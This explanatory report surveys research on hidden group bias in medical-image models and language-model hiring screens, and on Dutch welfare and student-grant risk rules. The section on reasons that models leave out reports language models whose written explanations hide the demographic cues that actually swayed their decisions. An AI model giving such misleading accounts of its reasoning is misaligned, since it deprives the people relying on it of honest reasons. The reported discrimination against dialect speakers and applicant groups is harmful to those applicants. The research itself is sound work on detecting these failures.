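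The work from 2025 and 2026 has added more to what is known about whether race can be predicted from medical images than about whether models rely on it. Race can be predicted from many more kinds of image than anyone had tested in 2022. Researchers have found shortcuts based on age in several settings, but the evidence for race is mixed. Brown and colleagues found that race affected detection of enlarged hearts, while Kim and colleagues, using linear tests, found almost no dependence on race across ten findings.

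### Removing an attribute that no input carries

A hospital cannot remove race from an X-ray by deleting a variable, and degrading the image enough to hide race would probably hide disease as well. Cropping can help when the information about race lies outside the organ being examined, as in the heart images. Chest X-rays can't be cropped this way, because most parts of the image reveal race.

Removing the attribute from the representation is also unreliable. Ritvij Sharma used two methods that left linear probes unable to predict age. For one model and set of photographs, a small neural network still predicted it with an AUC of about 0.72, the same as before the removal. An auditor using only a linear probe would have concluded that the removal had worked. Adversarial training can affect nonlinear information too, but in the experiment where Brown and colleagues exaggerated the link between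 age and effusion, it only about halved the inequality in error rates.

Changing the training data worked better in that experiment, even though the networks continued to encode age. Brown and colleagues compared networks that could predict age about equally well, with an average error of roughly nine years. The networks' performance differed by 47 per cent for each decade of age when the training data exaggerated the link between age and effusion, but by only 1.6 per cent when the researchers had balanced the ages of patients with and without effusion. Balancing the data had made age less useful for predicting disease, so relying on it would have done little to improve the networks' predictions.

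Balancing the data can reduce accuracy when an attribute is really linked to a disease. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women, so a model that ignored sex could be less accurate for both sexes. Balancing, adversarial training and every test of reliance described here also require a record of each patient's attribute, so a hospital that kept no record of race could not use them to find or correct a model's reliance on it.

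## Do language models discriminate when names and other identifiers are removed?

Unlike a hospital with an X-ray, an employer can delete the obvious identifiers from a résumé, such as the name, photograph and pronouns, before anyone reads it. Input review is difficult for the free text that remains, because the résumé is a single input and any phrase in it may carry information about a group. Even a second language, a volunteer post or the choice between two synonyms may do so.

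Employers increasingly give résumés to large language models. These programs learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and developers then train them further, partly on human ratings of their answers. The earlier formula for blind and aware predictions applies to a model fitted to a recorded outcome, such as default, but a general-purpose language model has usually not been trained on records of who did well in the job. How it treats a hobby on a résumé depends on associations in its training text and on the developer's later corrections, so information about a group can affect its decisions even if the group has no bearing on performance.

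### Hobbies and languages in Singapore

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much anonymised résumés still reveal and whether this affects decisions. They had a language model write one résumé for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore, with small weaknesses so that an addition could help as well as harm. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, in five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), which produced 4,000 variants. One might mention a robotics club, another baking or volunteering at a mosque. Work history and education stayed the same across all variants for a given job.

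Language models could identify the groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect. In a smaller test, professionals in Singapore did about as well once they had seen every marker. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

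They also removed the markers one category at a time. The table shows the results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Markers on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Gender emerged gradually as weak clues added up, while languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. But the table does not show that deleting languages would hide ethnicity, because they were always the last category removed. Deleting "Malay" would do little to hide ethnicity if volunteering at a mosque were still listed.

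The researchers then used 18 models as recruiters. In one test, a model chose between a variant and the same résumé without the added section, and a tie counted as half a win. In the other, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. On average, the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in the first test and 6.3 in the second.

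Some gap would appear even if the models chose at random, because one of the eight groups has to come first. But the models also largely agreed on the order, which is stronger evidence than the gap itself. Their agreement was between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the test and the prompt. Chinese and Caucasian résumés tended to do best, and Malay and Indian ones worst. In the direct comparisons, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of 8.

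Tan and colleagues also report a much larger departure from ideal behaviour in the scoring test, about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure reflects how rarely near-identical résumés all received the top score. It can be high even if every group does equally well, so it does not measure discrimination.

Asking the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences raised the average gap to 7.2 points in both tests. But some models improved while others got worse, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant. These results are thin evidence for Tan and colleagues' conclusion that explanations may amplify bias, but they are a better argument against relying on explanations as a remedy.

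### When a marker is also a qualification

These gaps show that the models reacted to the markers, but it is harder to tell whether they reacted to ethnicity or gender, because a marker may also be evidence of the applicant's suitability. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest, which a recruiter could reasonably value.

The first of Tan and colleagues' two replies is that Chinese résumés did best and Caucasian ones second in jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and neutral jobs, so job fit is unlikely to explain the whole ethnic gap. The evidence against job fit is weaker for gender. Chinese men came first in 15 of the 18 models for neutral jobs but in only 4 for jobs dominated by women, so the type of work did affect how the models treated the markers.

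Second, the researchers tested four models on résumés that differed only in the line about languages. Résumés listing languages associated with Chinese applicants had the highest win rate in all four models. Their lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points.

This removes the robotics club, but language skills can also matter to an employer. The researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer there might value Mandarin in any job that involves customers. A model could favour Mandarin for that reason without relying on ethnicity. The experiment is strong evidence that anonymised résumés reveal ethnicity and that traces of it change decisions, but weaker evidence that the models discriminated by ethnicity itself.

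### Word choice in German résumés

A marker need not be a fact about the applicant. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous questionnaires from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Several language models wrote a résumé for each pair. The researchers then removed the names and personal details and merged gendered job titles, so that the words for a male and a female consultant became the same. They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the original name from the remaining words.

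The classifier's AUC was 0.90 for résumés written by ChatGPT and 0.92 for those written by Gemini, but between 0.65 and 0.75 for those written by the open-weight Qwen models. The most informative word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more in résumés for women. ChatGPT's résumés for men more often used the gendered terms *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, and the gendered term remained informative even after the researchers merged its two forms. Someone reviewing the inputs would have no reason to suspect *Fachkraft*, which German writers often choose because it is inclusive.

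The classifier could hardly detect ethnicity, with an AUC between 0.50 (chance) and 0.58. This differs from the Singapore result largely because Tan and colleagues inserted ethnic markers, whereas Leininger and colleagues gave the writing models only a name. The classifier also counted only single words, so it could have missed clues in longer phrases.

The study measures only whether gender can be recovered from a résumé, because no model made a hiring decision. It also does not show that men and women write differently, since language models wrote every résumé and were given the name. But many applicants now use such models to draft or polish their applications. If they include their name in the prompt, the résumé may still reveal their gender after an employer deletes the name. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the prompt.

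### Names and newer models

Most audits of language models leave the name in, because swapping names is the easiest way to signal race while holding everything else constant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted a field experiment that sent fictitious applications to large US companies. It gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names.

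In the table, a positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female applicants. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic announced it in 2025, so the table uses 2025.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
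| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
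| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The oldest model favoured white applicants by slightly more than the 1.6 points found among employers in the field experiment. Nine of the later models significantly favoured Black applicants, and the other four had gaps too small to distinguish from zero. The oldest model dates from 2023, and a single model is weak evidence about its whole generation.

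It is less clear whether the gaps are shrinking. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may have moved towards neutrality as training methods matured, and OpenAI's models fit that account. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants. The gender gaps look more as if they are declining, since they are below 0.7 points for all four models from 2026.

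A model can be influenced by names even when its average gap between Black and white applicants is near zero. For GPT-oss-120b, changing only the name changed the decision in 2,803 pairs, almost 12 per cent of the total. The decision favoured the white applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421, so the effects nearly cancelled out. For Gemma-4-31B, the decision changed in only about 2 per cent of pairs, but the changes favoured Black applicants more consistently. Judged by the average gap alone, GPT-oss-120b would seem fairer than Gemma-4-31B, even though changing the name was about five times as likely to change its decision.

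The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept those warnings but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

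These effects were hard to predict. When three commercial models answered only "yes" or "no", adding Meta's description of its culture to the prompt produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, and adding the instruction about the top 10 per cent brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about as large.

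*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. A model could therefore pass an audit with one advertisement and fail with another.

### Dialect

Removing names removes the cue that developers have had most reason to correct for. Dialect can remain in a cover letter or a written answer, and the evidence suggests that models do discriminate based on it.

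The first major study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), adapted a linguistics method in which listeners judge speakers who say the same thing in different dialects. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models, up to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. They then measured which words each model was likely to use to describe the speaker, without mentioning race.

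The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

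When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models about African Americans directly, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. GPT-3.5's open stereotypes were more positive, but its associations with the dialect were no better. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed more prejudice against it.

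Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But all 19 rated people as less hireable, by an average of 30 points, when the same self-introduction was in African American English.

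Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the bias that auditors can easily see, and swapping names is a more familiar test than swapping dialects. If that is right, anonymisation could harm minority applicants, because it would remove their names, which now tend to help them, and leave their dialect, which hurts them.

However, the two numbers are not directly comparable. A name is one word in a biography, while dialect runs through the whole text. Törnberg used only 15 introductions in the dialect test and deliberately put many features of African American English into them. With little other information, a model may have judged the formality of the writing, which matters for some jobs. The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether the text had a professional tone.

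Researchers have run several experiments to separate racial bias from a general bias against non-standard language. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither adequately explained the stereotypes. But some of the penalty evidently does not depend on race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested was biased against speakers of regional dialects such as Bavarian, in both its associations and its decisions.

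In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared how language models treat two varieties of Nigerian English. Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and official business, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin. If the models reacted only to Nigerian identity, they should have treated the two alike. Ten open-weight models associated Pidgin and African American English with worse qualities than standard American English in every housing situation tested. They rated Nigerian Standard English above the American standard for prospective tenants, but penalised it more in closer relationships, such as with a future roommate.

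Prestige therefore explains part of the effect, but it cannot easily explain why an educated variety did worse for roommates than for tenants. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them, and because the study measured the probability of adjectives rather than decisions about housing.

Comparing applicants directly may increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the intelligence, politeness and other traits expressed in tweets. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, much as a model ranking candidates might see them together.

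Naming the dialect increased the gap further, and Bui and colleagues found the same in German. Hofmann and colleagues had found that models are more favourable when the group is explicit, but they named a racial group, while the later studies named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans when the group is named, but not when their dialect is named.

### Reasons that models leave out

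Employers may miss discrimination if they read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers instead of reviewing the inputs. Karvonen and Marks searched models' explanations in cases where they already knew that race or gender had affected the results, and found no mention of either. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and again found no acknowledgment of it in the explanations.

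Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for features that influence a model's decisions but rarely appear in its explanations. One language model reads sample applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. Another rewrites each application in two versions, one with the feature strengthened and one with it weakened. The model under test then decides on both. The search reports a feature if it shifts decisions significantly and appears in the model's stated reasons in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

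The researchers applied this to hiring, loans and university admissions with seven models. Most of the silent influences in hiring shifted decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Those involving race or gender generally favoured minorities and women, as in the tests with names.

One loan application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the text described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan on the grounds that the income was implausible for a janitor. When the text described the applicant as African American, the model approved the loan on the grounds that the same income was strong. Either explanation would have looked like an ordinary argument about income. Across 1,490 applications, the minority version did better by 6 points, and the explanations rarely mentioned ethnicity.

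That test stated the attribute outright, so it is evidence about models' explanations, not about decisions made without the attribute. The search also found features that could survive anonymisation. Adding fluency in Spanish to a résumé raised one model's acceptance rate by 4 points for a job that did not require it. In loan applications, two models favoured flawless English over text with grammatical errors, and formal over casual language, by 3 to 5 points. One of them rejected a casually worded request for a holiday loan, with the explanation that the purpose was a warning sign, but approved the same request in formal language.

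Such preferences could disadvantage immigrants, but they could also have a legitimate basis. Speaking Spanish is a skill, and a carefully written application might come from a careful borrower. The loan applications were synthetic and had no repayment records, so the experiment cannot show whether tone predicts default. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair.

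The search excludes features that a model mentions, whether or not they affected its decision, so a model that mentions race more often is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, frequently speculated about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. The search can also miss influences that a model doesn't mention. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features, the search found 34 of 40.

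### Editing race inside a model

Karvonen and Marks came closest to showing that a marker changes decisions because of what it reveals about race.

Researchers took résumés without names and added one line about belonging to a college's alumni network. For some applicants the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and for others it was Georgetown or Emory, which are mainly white but have broadly similar academic standing and are in the same two cities. Open-weight models given realistic prompts favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

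The researchers then edited the models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's representations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer, over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u, that stands for race. They also found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each list v with:

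v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far a list lies towards one racial group or the other. The edit moves every list to the midpoint and leaves information in other directions unchanged. The researchers made the same correction for gender.

In the college test and another demanding test, the original gaps reached 7.6 points, and the edit typically brought them below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

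This is the best evidence here that language models rely on an applicant's race when they haven't been told it. The direction came from separate texts that signalled race through names or direct statements, yet removing it also reduced the effect of an applicant's college. If the models had been responding only to the college's prestige or location, removing the direction should have made little difference. The result also contrasts with the chest X-ray models of Kim and colleagues, which lost almost no accuracy without linear information about race.

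The evidence is not conclusive, because names associated with Black Americans may also suggest a social class or region, and the direction could partly reflect those associations. The researchers tested the edit on only four open-weight models. The edit requires access to a model's internal calculations, which employers using a commercial model through its maker's interface do not normally have. Nobody has yet reported a similar edit for the Singapore résumés, where it could help show whether the models favoured Chinese applicants or simply valued Mandarin.

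## Do simpler models with hand-picked inputs avoid the problem?

Nobody can read a large language model or an image network from start to finish, so when one treats groups unequally, its complexity is an obvious possible cause. If complexity were the cause, a short rule built from a few familiar facts should avoid the problem. Dutch public bodies have tried two such systems, one with three inputs and one with fifteen, and outsiders obtained unusually good data on both.

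### Three criteria for checking student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, and some students claim the larger grant while secretly living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a points rule to help choose whom to check. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were young, or had a registered address close to their parents' home. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), an 18-year-old in vocational education who lived around the corner from their parents would attract attention sooner than a 22-year-old at a university on the other side of the country.

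DUO later hired Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The foundation's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes the rule as a linear model with no machine learning. Officials had chosen the criteria in 2010, largely from experience and "common sense". They based the points on data about 934 students, but left no record of how they had assembled the comparison group. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the rule discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. The rule contained nothing about ethnicity or nationality, but DUO does not seem to have asked whether the criteria correlated with either.

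DUO holds no data on students' origins, so nobody could measure this properly until the national statistics office supplied group figures in 2024. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to follow the 248,650 students who held the grant in February 2014. Students with a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, made up 22 per cent of grant holders, 36 per cent of those the rule rated high-risk, and 63 per cent of those staff then selected for a check. They were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk and three times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

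Because the rule used only three criteria, the auditors could trace where its share of this disparity came from. At the lowest vocational levels, 63 per cent of students had a non-European background, compared with 13 per cent at universities. The share was over 40 per cent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 per cent among those living at least 50 kilometres away. Age worked in the opposite direction, because students with this background were older on average and older students got fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two criteria.

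The rule's effect also depended on who was applying. In 2019 it put students with a non-European background in the high-risk categories slightly less often than students of Dutch origin. By then, many of the non-European group had no recorded parental address, so they fell into a separate "unknown" category. The grant also went mainly to vocational students, so the education criterion probably separated the groups less well.

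Staff added more to the disparity than the rule did. Among students with the same high-risk rating in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked for a check. Staff could see names and addresses, and were instructed to look for features such as living with relatives and to skip student houses. Their decisions were the hardest part of the system to inspect. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but it did not investigate what caused the difference.

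It is also unclear how well the criteria predicted misuse. DUO's targeted checks found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases in 2014, compared with 3.6 per cent in a random sample, but the targeted figure reflects the staff's choices as well as the rule. In random samples from 2014 and 2017, Algorithm Audit found no consistent link between misuse and either age or education, though some distances did predict misuse. The two samples covered 680 students and contained only about 25 cases of misuse, so they are better evidence that DUO had no basis for using age and education than that those criteria were useless. They were also too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often than others.

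The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In a letter to parliament that November (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024), the education minister wrote that the discrimination had no justification. A court had just excluded the evidence from one student's check for the same reason. The minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. This affects about 10,000 students and costs more than €47 million, excluding administrative costs. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

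In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state is liable for the damage and announced compensation in a second letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The state will offer those 10,000 or so students €2,000 each plus interest, or they can ask for an individual assessment instead. It will offer €500 each to about 12,000 others who had a home visit but no penalty. Up to 4,000 people whom DUO visited during earlier trials must come forward themselves. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the state treats the evidence against them as unlawfully obtained too.

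### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

DUO had never tested its rule for bias. When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, it took almost all the precautions that DUO had not. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Their story, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes how the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and published details of the system in a public register. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

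Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. It also dropped age and shortened the list of inputs in response to objections from a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which opposed the whole project.

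The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

In 2022 the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table gives results Lighthouse Reports published for this first version.

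| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern to the others, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

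These numbers imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. A model that learned to match the labels could therefore flag non-Dutch applicants more often without relying on nationality. The published results include no comparison with a model given nationality, so they cannot show whether Smart Check relied on it.

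Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly investigating Dutch people and women more often. This may help explain the model's behaviour. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing. A model trained on the results would learn to treat traits common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The model still wasn't given applicants' nationality when it scored them, but the city needed nationality data to retrain it. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

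The city then used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy, and went back to caseworkers.

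The model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating. This made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may be chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. Even if it treated the sexes alike, a 22 per cent difference in either direction would turn up about 8 per cent of the time. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists.

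Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting the model to correct it for another group widened that gap. The city had not looked at parents in its own tests.

### How simplifying can make group membership useful

Neither Dutch case shows what a more complex model would have done with the same people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a theoretical reason to think simplicity itself can harm a disadvantaged group.

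In their theory, a simple model looks at some facts about applicants and ignores the rest. It gives everyone who matches on the chosen facts the same score, which is their average. Short decision trees and models with few variables both work this way. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- Once all the facts are known, group membership makes no difference to the outcome. This is the situation called redundancy earlier, where D(X) is zero.
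- The better a combination of facts, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and no two averages happen to coincide unless the assumptions require it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the idea with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the college wants to admit the applicants most likely to graduate.

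| Grades | Essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Weak | Weak | 20% | 10 | 40 |

If a college considers both grades and essays, an applicant's group doesn't help it predict graduation, but group does help if the college looks only at grades. Applicants with strong grades have a 75 per cent chance of graduating on average, but the average is 77 per cent in the advantaged group and 70 per cent in the other, because fewer of the other group's members have strong essays. Among applicants with weak grades, the averages are 40 and 33 per cent, which is also a gap of 7 percentage points.

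The next table shows what happens when the college has 50 places and chooses at random among applicants with equal scores.

| What the college considers | Places for the disadvantaged group | Average chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and essays | 10 | 90% |
| Grades only | 15 | 75% |
| Grades and group | 0 | 77% |
| Grades, plus strong essays from the disadvantaged group | 19 | 77% |

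A college that cares only about graduation now has a reason to consider applicants' group membership, and doing so would shut out the disadvantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, adding group membership to any simplified blind model makes its selections more accurate and leaves the disadvantaged group with a smaller share of the places.

They also prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule beats it on both counts, as the last row beats the second. But that rule treats the two groups differently, which a lender could not legally do with race. Restoring the discarded facts alone does not guarantee a fairer result. In the example, reading everyone's essays cuts the disadvantaged group's places from 15 to 10, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a similar drop in their own example. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for replacing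 a simple blind model with a complex blind one if the aim is a more equal outcome.

Once the essays are gone, a postcode that tracks the group becomes useful to the college as a proxy, just as clues to applicants' sex became useful in Prince and Schwarcz's example, where the hiring data left out height. This adds to Gillis's objection that lists of approved inputs shut out data that could correct errors.

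"Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking whether applicants have a criminal record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records began using race to guess who had one.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. It did not hold in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, where adding race and gender improved the predictions. Real models also never have all the facts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that even complex machine-learning models discard some detail to avoid fitting noise, so the problem is not limited to models people would call simple. The theorem does not show how large the effect will be in practice.

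DUO's rule shows the loss of information. The agency wanted to know whether students lived at their registered address, and it used distance from their parents as a crude substitute. An honest student who rented a room two streets from their parents got the same points as one who had never moved out. Students with a non-European background more often lived close to their parents, so this error affected them more often. Nobody knows whether the rest of the theory applies, because there are no reliable figures on actual misuse by group.

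### The case for rules people can read

The main argument for simple models is that people can find, debate and remove the proxies in them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that simple rules may be easier to audit and let more people take part in designing them. The student-finance case supports this. DUO's three criteria had 4, 5 and 9 categories, giving 180 combinations, and the statistics office could report the share of students with a migration background for each one. The auditors could then identify the two criteria responsible, and the random samples provided no good reason to keep one of these, education. A lender whose model uses thousands of inputs could not check every combination this way.

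But readable criteria help only if someone checks them for bias. DUO's criteria appeared in letters to parliament and in court rulings from 2012 onwards. Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency about bias in that time, though the minister's 2024 letter mentions earlier signals about unwanted effects, on which the ministry and DUO failed to act properly. Either way, the rule stayed in use for eleven years while its criteria were public. It ended only after journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO, and learned that 367 of 376 had a migration background.

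Amsterdam's Smart Check shows a different limit. Outsiders could build an imaginary applicant and see how the model would score them, but this did not tell them why the bias had reversed. A readable model shows how each input affects a score, but not how those inputs are distributed among Dutch and non-Dutch people or among future applicants. The city learned that only from records of who had been wrongly flagged.

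### What complexity creates and what it hides

Ordinary facts are linked to protected attributes before anyone builds a model. Students with a migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so any system that gave points for either would have singled them out. Labels that reflect past suspicion and targets that measure the wrong thing also exist before the model does. A short rule therefore has the same problems as a complex model, although in a complex model it is harder to tell which input or label is responsible.

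Complexity creates the proxies that exist only when inputs are combined, like district and housing tenure in the imaginary town. A scorecard with three criteria leaves little room for them. Having many inputs causes a separate problem, because weak clues to the protected attribute can add up even in a readable formula.

An organisation that replaces an opaque model with a short scorecard therefore removes some proxies and can trace the rest more easily. But the remaining proxies may become more useful for prediction if the scorecard leaves out facts that had made group membership irrelevant. To check whether this has happened, the organisation still needs data on race or nationality, which Amsterdam had and DUO did not.

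## When does acting on a proxy count as acting on the attribute itself?

The auditors of the Dutch student-finance rule could measure how strongly distance from the parental home was correlated with migration background, but the correlation does not settle whether a rule about distance should count as a rule about background. The answer matters most in US law, where a decision based on race needs a far stronger justification than one that merely affects racial groups unequally.

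*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025), a draft by a law professor, separates a practical problem from a conceptual one. The practical problem is how to stop a model from using proxies when it can replace each forbidden input with another. The conceptual problem is what makes an input a proxy, and nobody can judge a solution to the practical problem without answering that question.

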